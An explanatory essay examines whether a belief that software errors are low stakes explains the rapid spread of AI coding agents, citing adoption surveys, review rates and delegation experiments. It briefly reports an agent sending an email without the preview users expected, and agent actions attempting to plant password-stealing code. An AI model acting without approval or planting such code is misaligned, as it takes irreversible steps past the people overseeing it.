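# Perceived Low Stakes, the Fast Adoption of AI Coding Agents, and the Unpriced Harms of Software Failure

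## What does it mean to say that software errors are low stakes?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, runs commands, changes files and uses outside services. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub each released one in the first half of 2025, and software development soon became the most common use of AI agents. In the traffic sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

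One explanation for that lead is a belief that software errors do little harm. On this view, a surgeon's mistake can kill a patient and a lawyer's can lose a client their house, but a programmer's mistake means that a page looks wrong until somebody fixes it. If many people believe this, they may adopt coding agents sooner and watch them less closely than they otherwise would. If they are mistaken, the harm may fall on people who never chose the software.

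### One ordinary task

Earlier AI tools for programmers only suggested code. Some completed the line the programmer was typing, like predictive text on a phone, and chat assistants returned code that the programmer had to paste into place. An agent uses tools to make the changes itself, while the person can, as Anthropic puts it, "watch, redirect, or step away".

Suppose a developer maintains a small app that imports a list of books from a text file. The app shows an empty row at the bottom of the list, and the developer asks a coding agent to remove it. The agent gathers context, acts, checks the result, and repeats, as described in Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works*.

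1. The agent searches the project for the code that imports the file, and reads it. The file ends in a blank line, which the app treats as a book with no title.
2. It edits one line of code, so that the program ignores the last line of the file.
3. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software gives the expected results. If one fails, the agent reads the error message, edits again and reruns the tests.
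4. It saves the change on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and the developer or the agent opens a pull request: a proposed change that a person can read before accepting it.
5. The developer accepts, and a release script sends the new version to users.

Products divide these steps differently between the agent and the developer. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent creates the branch, describes its changes and uploads them in the background, and the developer decides when to open the pull request.

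Autonomy means how much of this an agent does without a person approving each step. Auto-approval is a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission each time. In February 2026, Claude Code still asked before each action by default. Now, by default in most interactive sessions, a second program reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, without asking the user. The agent can run any command its user can, so if the right passwords are on the machine, it can also change a live database or carry out the release.

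The fix in this example is wrong. It works for every file that ends in a blank line, including the sample file in the tests. But when a file has no blank line at the end, the app drops the last book and shows no error message.

### Four claims in one belief

The strongest case for treating software errors as low stakes is that they are easy to catch and undo. Developers can test code before anyone relies on it, and computers report many errors automatically. A developer can also restore the previous version with one command, whereas no one can take back a wrong dose of medicine. On this argument, a bad change wastes an afternoon of the developer's time, so it makes sense to let an agent experiment with code in ways that no hospital would allow with patients.

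That case rests on four separate claims about a software error:

- it injures nobody;
- people can undo it;
- somebody notices it quickly;
- it falls on whoever made it.

The stakes of a software error are how severe it would be, whether it could be undone, and how many people it would affect. Perceived stakes are what the person deciding believes the stakes to be, and that person may be wrong. The damage from an error is roughly the number of people affected, times what each loses per day, times the days until someone repairs it, plus whatever the repair cannot restore. Harmlessness, reversibility and quick detection each reduce part of this total. Who bears the losses does not change the total, but it matters because people who bear their own losses have a reason to take care without anyone else making them.

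One meaning is that software errors injure nobody, a claim people usually make by contrast with other fields. printf-scanf's *Coding agent success*, an undated post on a developer's blog, lists legal, financial and medical mistakes as costly and adds that "Coding is more forgiving." Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, says "A bug in code is annoying" and contrasts that with a mistake in a medical record. These posts are evidence only that people hold this view, not that it is true. Anthropic is more guarded in the February study, which expects agents to move into fields "many of which carry higher stakes than fixing a bug". That ranks software below many of those fields without calling it harmless. The study's risk ratings fit the remark rather badly. Anthropic had its Claude model rate agent actions from 1 (no consequences if something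 goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and installing bug fixes on live web applications averaged 3.6, the same as responding to fire emergencies. These are a model's estimates of single actions, some of them perhaps simulated, so the tie means little, but "fixing a bug" plainly covers jobs with very different stakes.

Developers give mixed answers about the stakes of their work. In *Software Developers*, an entry in the US Labor Department's O*NET database, 13% said that a mistake they could not easily correct would usually be "not serious at all", and 30% said "fairly serious". No responsibility for the health and safety of others was reported by 58%, and a very high degree by 13%. O*NET files that question under the safety of other workers, so a developer whose software endangers its users could truthfully answer "none".

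Software errors are usually compared with those of self-driving cars. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Patel repeats an argument he says he often hears: self-driving took so long because its failures are so harmful, and coding agents would be much harder to release if they had to go seven years without a mistake, as human drivers roughly do. Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, disagrees that software is different. He exempts "vibe coding", his term for describing a program to an AI and taking whatever seems to work. But in code that businesses run on, he argues, any mistake can create a flaw that attackers can use, and the possible damage is "almost unbounded". His example is the leak of hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. Such a leak cannot be undone, so an error can carry high stakes even if it physically injures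 no one.

The contrast often rests on a more academic argument, made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI spreads slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A major reason, they argue, is that nobody can foresee every condition in which a complex model will run. They cite Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in testing but did not help doctors reach it. Regulators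 such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce the slow pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say in that argument that software is low stakes. They also expect slow adoption outside safety-critical fields, because organisations take time to change how they work. Anyone who uses their argument to explain the rise of coding agents has to add the premise that software belongs among the low-consequence tasks.

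**People can undo software errors.** Karpathy largely accepts this, saying that bits are "completely changeable" and far easier to work with than anything physical. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can go back by pressing a key twice. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding does not restore files that the agent changed by running commands, or most edits by the helper agents it starts. It also does not reach databases, outside services or software already released. Standard version control, which stores the history of a project's code, covers some of those gaps, but it cannot recall an email or a payment. In the February study, only 0.8% of agent actions looked irreversible, but Anthropic judged each action in isolation, so an edit counted as reversible even if the edited program later harmed someone.

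**Somebody notices it quickly.** The developer Simon Willison (2025) makes the best case for this in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. Language models sometimes invent commands. An invention in an essay can go unnoticed, but an invented command produces an error as soon as someone runs the code, and an agent that runs its own code can often fix the error itself. Willison calls this fact checking "for free". But he limits the point to invented commands. He thinks the real risk is code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing, which he says happens all the time. The book import is a mistake of this kind.

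**The harm falls on whoever made the software.** People rarely say this outright, but they imply it when they use words like "annoying", which describe how a bug feels to the person who has to fix it. This assumption also helps explain a common attitude to personal projects. In July 2026 Willison wrote that agents had made code so easy to produce that throwing it away and starting again carries much less "psychological baggage". That is a sound way to think about code that only its author uses. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* similarly distinguishes a simple website, which AI can already handle with little or no supervision, from software that thousands of people depend on, which must also be secure, maintainable and someone's responsibility when it fails.

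Another version of the low-stakes belief is limited to the present. *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a post on the forum LessWrong named after the Claude Code option that turns off permission requests, lists the standard reasons people give for running agents unrestricted. The first is "It's not dangerous yet". The post accepts this as a reasonable claim about today's models but expects it to become less true.

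### The same line in three places

The faulty line of code from the book app, which ignores the last line of a file, could appear in any program that reads a list, and its effect on people depends on the list.

In the hobby app, the low-stakes belief is close to right. One book goes missing from the screen, but nobody is harmed, the file still contains the title, and a corrected import restores it. The only person affected is the owner, who asked for the change. An owner with four hundred books might not notice the error for a year, but the delay does no harm here. Errors in a private project can be more serious. Alberto Chierici, who wrote the Gradient Institute piece, built an app for his wife that holds sensitive health data, and he used Claude Code to finish and release a complex feature in about an hour and a half. A mistake in such an app could permanently expose her medical details.

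Now suppose the same line of code is in a payroll system that a software company sells to employers. Every two weeks, the system reads a file of hours worked, with one stretch of work per line. Some employers' files end in a blank line and are processed correctly. For the rest, the system drops the last entry, and one worker is underpaid by an hour or two. Nobody is physically hurt. The software company can correct the code in minutes, and the employer can pay what it owes, but neither can undo a bank charge the worker ran up in the meantime. The error takes a long time to find because the employer's total is off by one entry among thousands, and only a worker who checks the payslip against their own record is in a position to notice.

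The claim that errors fall on whoever made them is false in this case. The worker is a third party, someone harmed by software who neither built it nor chose to deploy it. If a thousand employers have files of the troublesome kind, 26 pay runs a year lose 26,000 entries, mostly from different people. This harm is diffuse, meaning it is spread over many people who each lose too little to complain or sue. It is also likely to be an unpriced harm, which economists call an externality, because it falls on others and so does not enter the decision of whoever causes it. When the software company decides whether a person should review the agent's edits, it counts the reviewer's salary but not the workers' missing pay. A loss of the same size would be priced if workers reclaimed the money from their employers, and the employers from the software company, because the company would then bear the loss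 and have a reason to prevent it.

The third setting is a router, a device that passes data between networks. Phone calls now travel largely as data, and this router carries calls to an emergency centre. It loads its routes from a file, but the faulty code skips the last line, which holds the backup path. The error may have no effect for months, because the main path works and every test call gets through. When the main path fails, so do the calls. An engineer who finds the cause can load the missing route within minutes, but someone who could not reach an ambulance may already have died. The callers are even more clearly third parties than the workers were, since most of them have never heard of the router's maker. The chance of this happening in any given month is small, because the main path has to fail while the backup is missing, and networks often have further backups. The router's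 software is still safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure or kill, although the same software would not be safety-critical in an office router that handles only email.

The three cases look alike to the developer, who sees one altered line, passing tests, and a change that can still be undone. The developer judges the stakes at that point, but most of what determines them happens after release. The three cases might even involve the same line, because programmers routinely publish code for reading files as free components that others build into their products. Whoever approves a change to such a component may not know whether a book list, a payroll or a telephone network depends on it.

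## How quickly have coding agents spread, and how much do they do unsupervised?

In 2025 about three in ten developers used AI agents at work. By mid-2026 most did, and in a large survey of professionals nine in ten used coding agents every week. It is harder to say how much of this work people supervise, because an agent can write code, get it accepted into a project and release it to users, and people often quote a figure for one of these steps as if it covered all three.

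### How many developers use agents

Many of the figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) is based on a survey of more than 49,000 people. In April 2026, the site asked 1,100 people the same question about agents for a follow-up, *Agents on a leash* (2026). Its next full survey, with more than 30,000 responses, appeared that October in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, including agents of its own, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

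| Survey | Whose answers count | Use agents | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | all who answered | 31% | 14% |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | all who answered | 59% | 37% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | professional developers, at work | 90% (at least weekly) | 68% |
| Stack Overflow, October 2026 | people who already use AI tools | 66% | 73% (of those using coding assistants or agents) |

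Only the first two rows cover the same question, so they are the best measure of growth. The April sample was small but does not seem to have been full of enthusiasts, since 21% used no AI at all, up from 14% the year before.

The October figure is slightly higher than 59%, but it leaves out everyone who uses no AI. Stack Overflow also reworded its questions about AI tools for 2026 (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026), and its respondents are volunteers who mostly hear of the survey through its own site. JetBrains weighted its answers to resemble the world's developers. Its higher figure is probably also due to the later date and the restriction to professionals. The date matters because use of Claude Code at work rose from 18% of developers in January to 39% by the middle of the year.

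Another way to measure adoption is to look for traces that agents leave in public code. On GitHub, which hosts much of that code, these include instruction files written for agents and commits (saved sets of changes) co-signed by an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found such traces in 15–19% of projects in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which covers 128,018 projects, estimated 22–29%. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the count in April and found traces in 26–33% of those older projects and in 72–76% of projects started since the end of August 2025.

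The lower end of each range counts projects with a direct trace of an agent, and the upper end adds an estimate for projects where agents left none. Among new projects with instruction files, 73% also had signed commits, so signatures missed about a quarter of them. Robbes and colleagues assumed that signatures miss the same share of agent-using projects without the files, and raised the estimate accordingly.

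A project needs only a single file to count as an adopter, but agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 41% of the new adopters, compared with 21% of the older ones. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, though, so 72% would be a poor estimate for a bank's software.

In the most recent count, from the end of November 2026, 17.8% of the 1,990 latest public pull requests sampled for Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) carried an agent's mark. The same index reports 30.1% for October across projects in 32 programming languages. Its weekly series may be unreliable, because it shows GitHub's Copilot agent dropping from tens of thousands of pull requests a week to 170, which looks more like a counting error than a collapse in use.

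### Writing, merging and releasing

In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers reported that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. Developers wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges.) Only 22% of developers said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. So only a minority have largely stopped writing code, and the survey figures don't show whether those developers read the code agents write for them.

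Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the project's main code. Figures on how often humans review agents' pull requests at this step seem to conflict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found that 84% had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. A separate count by Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of human review for 61.4%.

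Neither number measures the share of agent code that entered a project unread, because a maintainer can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment. Projects also turn down many pull requests. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed.

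Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests merged in July and August 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had some following, and found that 56% had no human reviewer. It counted only reviewers other than the author, so a pull request counted as unreviewed even if a developer ran the agent under their own account, read every line and then merged the result. The sample is also small, and the rate differed widely between agents.

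Review of agent-written code has become more common as agents have spread. In May 2025, 34% of the projects that received agent pull requests merged all of them without review, and by February 2026 that share had fallen to 13%, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Human-written changes got more review throughout this period. These figures cover only public projects, and most commercial software is private.

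Agents do less of the work of releasing software, which means putting the new version in front of users. In the October survey, 67% of developers who used AI for their work had it generate code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Among the April respondents, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

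That reluctance may be weakening. Sessions devoted to operating software, which includes releasing, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of Claude Code use between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A person may have watched every one of those sessions, so this is not a rate of unsupervised release either. Some teams, however, automatically release whatever they merge, so any code they merge without review is also released without review, even if no agent touches the live system.

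### What people let agents do while they work

Pull requests show what happens when the work is finished. The main evidence of what happens during the work is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The second is its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message, but could not reliably join them into sessions.

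Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work an agent does before it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

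That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. People therefore interrupt mostly to get the task done. An interruption shows that someone is at the keyboard, but not that they would notice a change that works now and later harms someone else.

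Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

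Supervision also declines as tasks become more complex. On the API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Claude Code makes up for a little of this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Nobody has shown that it stops at the right moments, though.

The June study of about 400,000 sessions gives a sense of what a person can check. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it, such as which files to change. Agents took around ten actions per prompt on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. Expert users got about twelve actions per prompt and novices about five.

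All the Claude Code figures come from interactive sessions. They exclude the least supervised work, in which developers start the agent from a script and leave. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. The February figures also predate the switch to automatic review as the default.

### Scoring one action at a time

Claude judged which actions looked irreversible (0.8%) and assigned the February study's risk scores. Anthropic gave it each sampled tool call with the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Claude also rated autonomy from 1 to 10, where a low score meant the agent was following explicit instructions and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

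Sending meeting reminders, for instance, scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The highest-risk group, at 6.0, was attempts to plant hidden code that steals passwords for outside services, though Anthropic suspects many of these were security tests.

Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, so Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as measurements. When staff manually checked the labels for human involvement, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was. The study's figure of 73% of actions with a human in the loop is therefore an upper bound. Averaging also hides rare disasters, because one disastrous action among a thousand harmless ones barely changes the mean.

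A deeper problem is that harm often comes from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a file to test a fix, later saves the whole folder to the project, and then makes the project public at the user's request. Developers do each of these things every day, and a rater might give each a 2, but together they publish the customers' addresses. Claude could see the earlier conversation when it rated the last step, but if the steps reached the API as separate requests, nothing linked them.

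Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, a much larger share of sessions can include one. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, or roughly 40 actions. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and were spread at random across sessions, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as sending email to customers.

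The scores also don't account for harm that starts after release. The payroll edit would probably get a low score, because the number of employers using the software might not appear in the edit or the conversation about it.

### Medicine, law and finance

Anthropic sampled actions, not agents or users, so an agent that edits sixty files counts sixty times, while one that looks up an insurance claim and drafts a reply might count twice. Software is well ahead, but its lead in the number of agents at work could be a good deal smaller than its lead in the API sample. The sample also covers only one company's models. It does not support the suggestion in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that agents are almost absent from finance, customer service or sales.

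In Stack Overflow's April survey, daily use of agents was 55% in fintech, 44% in software development, 36% in healthcare, 35% in government, 31% in banking and 17% in energy. The survey had 1,100 respondents across 13 industries, so gaps of a few points mean little. More importantly, most respondents were developers, so the healthcare figure describes people who build software for hospitals and insurers, not doctors. The survey still suggests that coding agents are already used on software in fields where people consider errors serious.

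Coding agents are also spreading to other professions. In its June study, Anthropic inferred users' occupations from clues in their sessions, such as legal filings or clinical data. Business and financial occupations were the largest group after software-related ones, and management, sales and legal occupations were among the fastest growing. One of Anthropic's examples is a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. In sessions that produced code, people outside software reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software professionals. Passing tests is a weak check on a script like the lawyer's, because the script gives no error message when it wrongly clears a contract, and the person relying on it may not be able to read the code.

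## Is low stakes the reason software went first?

If people expect programming errors to do little harm, they could adopt coding agents faster for three reasons. They hand over work more readily, ask for less proof that an agent is reliable before using it, and meet fewer gatekeepers, such as managers, insurers, professional bodies and regulators, who could refuse or delay its use.

Suppose an agent saves a person S dollars of time on each task but makes mistakes on an extra fraction E of tasks that the person would have got right. If the person deciding thinks each mistake costs L dollars, delegating seems worthwhile when S is greater than E × L. For example, if the agent saves $50 per task and makes one extra mistake in every twenty tasks, delegating is worthwhile as long as a mistake costs less than $1,000. A developer who expects a bug to take an hour to fix will delegate, while a lawyer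 who imagines a client losing a house will not, even if the lawyer's agent is just as good.

L is the loss the decider expects, so it omits any harm the decider doesn't consider. If a developer never thinks of the worker whose pay goes missing, L excludes that worker's loss. The calculation also allows for explanations unrelated to stakes. Agents may make fewer extra mistakes in code than in other work, or save more money there.

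### Turning down a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when people know that it does better than a human. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reluctance grows with the stakes. In the study, 143 students at a German university imagined running a business that sells a service, and chose either an algorithm or a human expert to provide it. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Each student earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

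Each student saw one of six services. Three were grave: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. On average, students rated the seriousness of a failure at 9.0 out of 10 for the grave services and 6.5 for the others.

Driving differs from matchmaking in many ways besides the stakes, so the same research group then varied the stakes of a single business decision. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) gave 150 students this decision and the same odds, with a management consultant as the expert. Half of them read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that a failure could destroy the company.

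| Who chose | Rejected the better algorithm, lower stakes | Rejected it, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Six services, 143 students | 29.2% | 49.3% |
| One business decision, 150 students | 17.3% | 30.7% |
| – the 99 business students among them | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| – the other 51 students | 30.4% | 21.4% |

The direction of the overall result surprised the researchers in 2023, who had predicted that students would think harder when more was at stake and so choose the better option more often. In the sum, E is negative here because the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the expert, so higher stakes should count in the algorithm's favour. The students who rejected it may have felt uneasy about giving a grave task to a machine, or they may not have believed the numbers. Disbelief is a real problem in the six-service experiment, because computers already forecast the weather well but could not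 yet drive reliably. When the researchers regrouped the services by how far computers already did the work, the difference was nearly as clear as it was for seriousness.

The business experiment avoids that problem, but its result is weaker than it looks. The difference across all 150 students just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). It was much clearer among business students (p = 0.008), who the researchers suggest may have been more familiar with this kind of decision. The other 51 students leaned slightly the other way. That could easily be chance, but so could some of the large effect among business students. Earlier findings were also mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite a study in which people's view of an algorithm did not depend on how much its error would harm someone, for example by wrongly denying them a loan or job.

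Higher stakes probably make people somewhat less willing to use an algorithm. But even when a company's survival was at stake, about seven in ten students chose the computer. An effect of this size could not by itself produce software's lead in Anthropic's data.

The effect could grow if several people had to agree, because each person's mild reluctance would compound. Suppose five people at a hospital each had to approve an algorithm, and each decided independently at the rates in the six-service experiment. All five would approve a grave use about 3% of the time and a minor one about 18% of the time. Real committee members persuade each other, so their decisions would not be independent, but gatekeepers could still matter more than the feelings of any one user.

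### Letting an agent act

Those students chose who would do a job but, unlike users of agents, did not give a program the power to change things. Two 2026 experiments come closer to that.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates sixteen tasks in a small web application they had built for managing users and posts. Fifty of the students could either click through the pages themselves or ask an AI assistant to do the task. These students sent the assistant about 0.39 messages per task both for reading records and for deleting them, although the researchers had expected them to use it freely for reading and avoid it for deleting. They sent the fewest messages, 0.25 per task, for updating records, but the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation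 in use, more than the type of task did.

Dizon and colleagues call the finding on risk inconclusive, since a count of messages cannot show whether someone worded a deletion request more carefully. The deletions were also assigned tasks in an application built for the experiment. Students had little reason to worry about them, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who could lose something.

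In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students did five everyday tasks and, for each one, rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The researchers classed one task, writing and sending an email to a professor, as moderate stakes. They classed another, finding the right version of an assignment to hand in and checking that it was complete, as high stakes.

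Students were more cautious about the email than the assignment, even though the assignment had higher stakes. Their wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 for the email, 2.85 for looking up a payment deadline, and 2.40 for the assignment. Trust was also lowest for the email, which the agent had sent without showing a preview. All 20 students objected to that, including one who admitted having told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

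Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students were bothered by an action that reached another person and could not be undone. They add that the two tasks differ in several ways, so their study cannot isolate the cause. One important difference is that in one task the agent only recommended a file, and the student still had to hand it in. Much of a coding agent's work is similar, because somebody still decides whether to accept its changes. Some developers may therefore be relaxed about agents because they expect to make the final decision, not because they think bugs are harmless. The same developers might be much warier of an agent that can release software to customers.

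Stakes also play only a modest role in how much people say they want to delegate to AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of each of 45 tasks, covering nine areas of life, they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Respondents wanted to delegate more in travel (an average of 2.40) than in physical health (1.95) or mental health (1.51). But a task's effect on the well-being of people they cared about made no measurable difference after adjusting for trust in the agent, expected savings and other factors. Trust had by far the strongest link to delegation, with each additional point on a five-point trust scale going with almost half a point more delegation.

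That analysis may hide part of the effect of stakes. If people trust an agent less because a task is serious, comparing people with equal trust removes that difference. The question was also about people the respondent cared about, not strangers, who make up most of the third parties harmed by software.

### What carries over to professionals

Most of these participants were students, so the results may understate how reluctant experts are to use algorithms in high-stakes work. Unlike the participants, a surgeon or an engineer rarely has an exact success rate for both options. Professionals also have their own skills to compare with the machine's, and some evidence suggests that this makes them harder to persuade. Filiz and colleagues cite studies of sales agents and of doctors reading chest X-rays in which the more experienced people seemed more averse to algorithms.

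Professionals can also lose their reputation or be sued. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), decision makers in several fields weighed legal, professional and reputational risks before adopting AI, and one described using it as "at your own peril". Another found it much easier to contemplate AI for low-stakes administrative processes than for decisions that affect patients. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews research in which judges and air traffic controllers raised similar worries about reliability and responsibility. These accounts of people's reasons support the idea that high stakes slow adoption among professionals, but they don't measure by how much.

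The evidence is thinnest on whether people ask for less proof when they think the stakes are low. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) comes closest, surveying how accurate people need AI to be. But its categories put a surgeon together with someone drafting an internal memo, and its limitations section calls for future surveys to separate tasks by stakes. In the OpenClaw experiment, students' wish to check the agent's result ranged from 3.15 to 3.80 across the five tasks, with no significant difference. With only 20 participants, this is weak evidence against this part of the explanation.

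### Other reasons software could have gone first

Other explanations for software's lead have better support than low stakes, and some of them overlap with it.

**Computers can check code.** The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Checking matters in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Someone has to judge an essay's quality to assign that reward, but a computer can run thousands of tests on code in the time a person takes to read one answer.

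*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using agents to turn past changes in software projects into training tasks. For each task, an agent set up a working copy of the project, wrote a program to check solutions, ran it, and fixed what failed. Other models reviewed the checks to find any that required something the instructions never mentioned, rejected a correct solution written in a different way, or reported success whatever the code did. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), feedback from running tests made it possible to train several recent coding models, although flawed test suites limit the method.

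Tests also help after training, because an agent can run them and correct itself. Both effects make E smaller in the sum. These effects are mostly separate from low stakes, since a test can be as good for an insulin pump as for a game. But tests can also make people too confident. Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes years to build but any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not that the site leaks passwords. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that an agent that misunderstands a task can write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

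Software may have gone first because programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with manuals, discussions and accounts of what went wrong. Vivek Haldar argues in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that models learned from this material how programmers work as well as what code looks like, so they learned to run the tests after a change. In most other professions, much of the necessary knowledge is in experts' heads. This explanation is plausible, but Haldar offers no measurements. It is also mostly independent of stakes, although hospitals cannot publish patients' records as programmers publish code partly because disclosure could hurt people.

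**The builders were the first users.** Haldar also points out that people who develop AI models are programmers themselves. They notice a coding agent's faults, fix them, and use the better agent to build the next one. Anthropic likewise says that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. This can explain why software started first, but it would explain less of the lead as companies build agents for other professions. Developers who test an agent on their own tools also suffer from its mistakes themselves, so early experience with agents came from a setting where the low-stakes belief was close to true.

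**Software may have gone first because programmers' time is expensive.** Wage data give this some support. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared the wording of about 888,000 "skills", files in which people describe a job for an agent to do, with the tasks of 748 occupations. Computer programmers ranked highest, followed by software testers, management analysts and software developers. Among occupations that current AI tools could help equally, better-paid ones had more matching skills. An occupation with twice the pay scored higher on this measure by about half the gap between a typical low-scoring occupation and a typical high-scoring one.

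The files came from GitHub, where programmers are heavily overrepresented, but results from a separate marketplace were similar. Surgeons and dentists were near the bottom, along with roofers and bartenders. All four groups work with their hands, which seems to explain their position better than stakes do.

The strongest predictor was whether AI tools could do the work, which alone accounted for 44% of the variation in scores between occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that growth in what AI can do explained half of the differences in worker-reported adoption. But *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) notes that adoption varies widely even between occupations that seem equally suited to AI.

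Within the unexplained part, Lee and colleagues found that occupations requiring a master's degree or more scored well below others that AI could help equally, and the gap widened as pay rose. They suggest that expert work is hard to specify in advance, or that professionals choose to control how fast others codify it. High stakes could also explain the gap, because this group includes doctors and lawyers, but Lee and colleagues did not measure stakes.

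**In most places, people can write software and offer it to the public without a licence**, whereas doctors and lawyers need one to practise. Lee and colleagues note that individuals wrote and published the skills in their data without going through the purchasing and approval that new workplace technology normally requires. The lack of licensing is partly a result of perceived stakes, though, since governments license doctors largely because bad ones are dangerous. If governments don't license programmers because bugs seem harmless, then easy entry is one way the belief in low stakes speeds adoption.

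**People can undo changes to code.** This explanation overlaps with low stakes, because the stakes depend partly on whether a mistake can be undone. Developers can often withdraw a faulty release, which limits the harm it does. But an agent can also make a thousand mistakes in an isolated copy of a project before anyone uses the result, and it can do this as safely with a pacemaker's code as with a game's. Much of the advantage that people attribute to low stakes may really come from this ability to practise on a copy.

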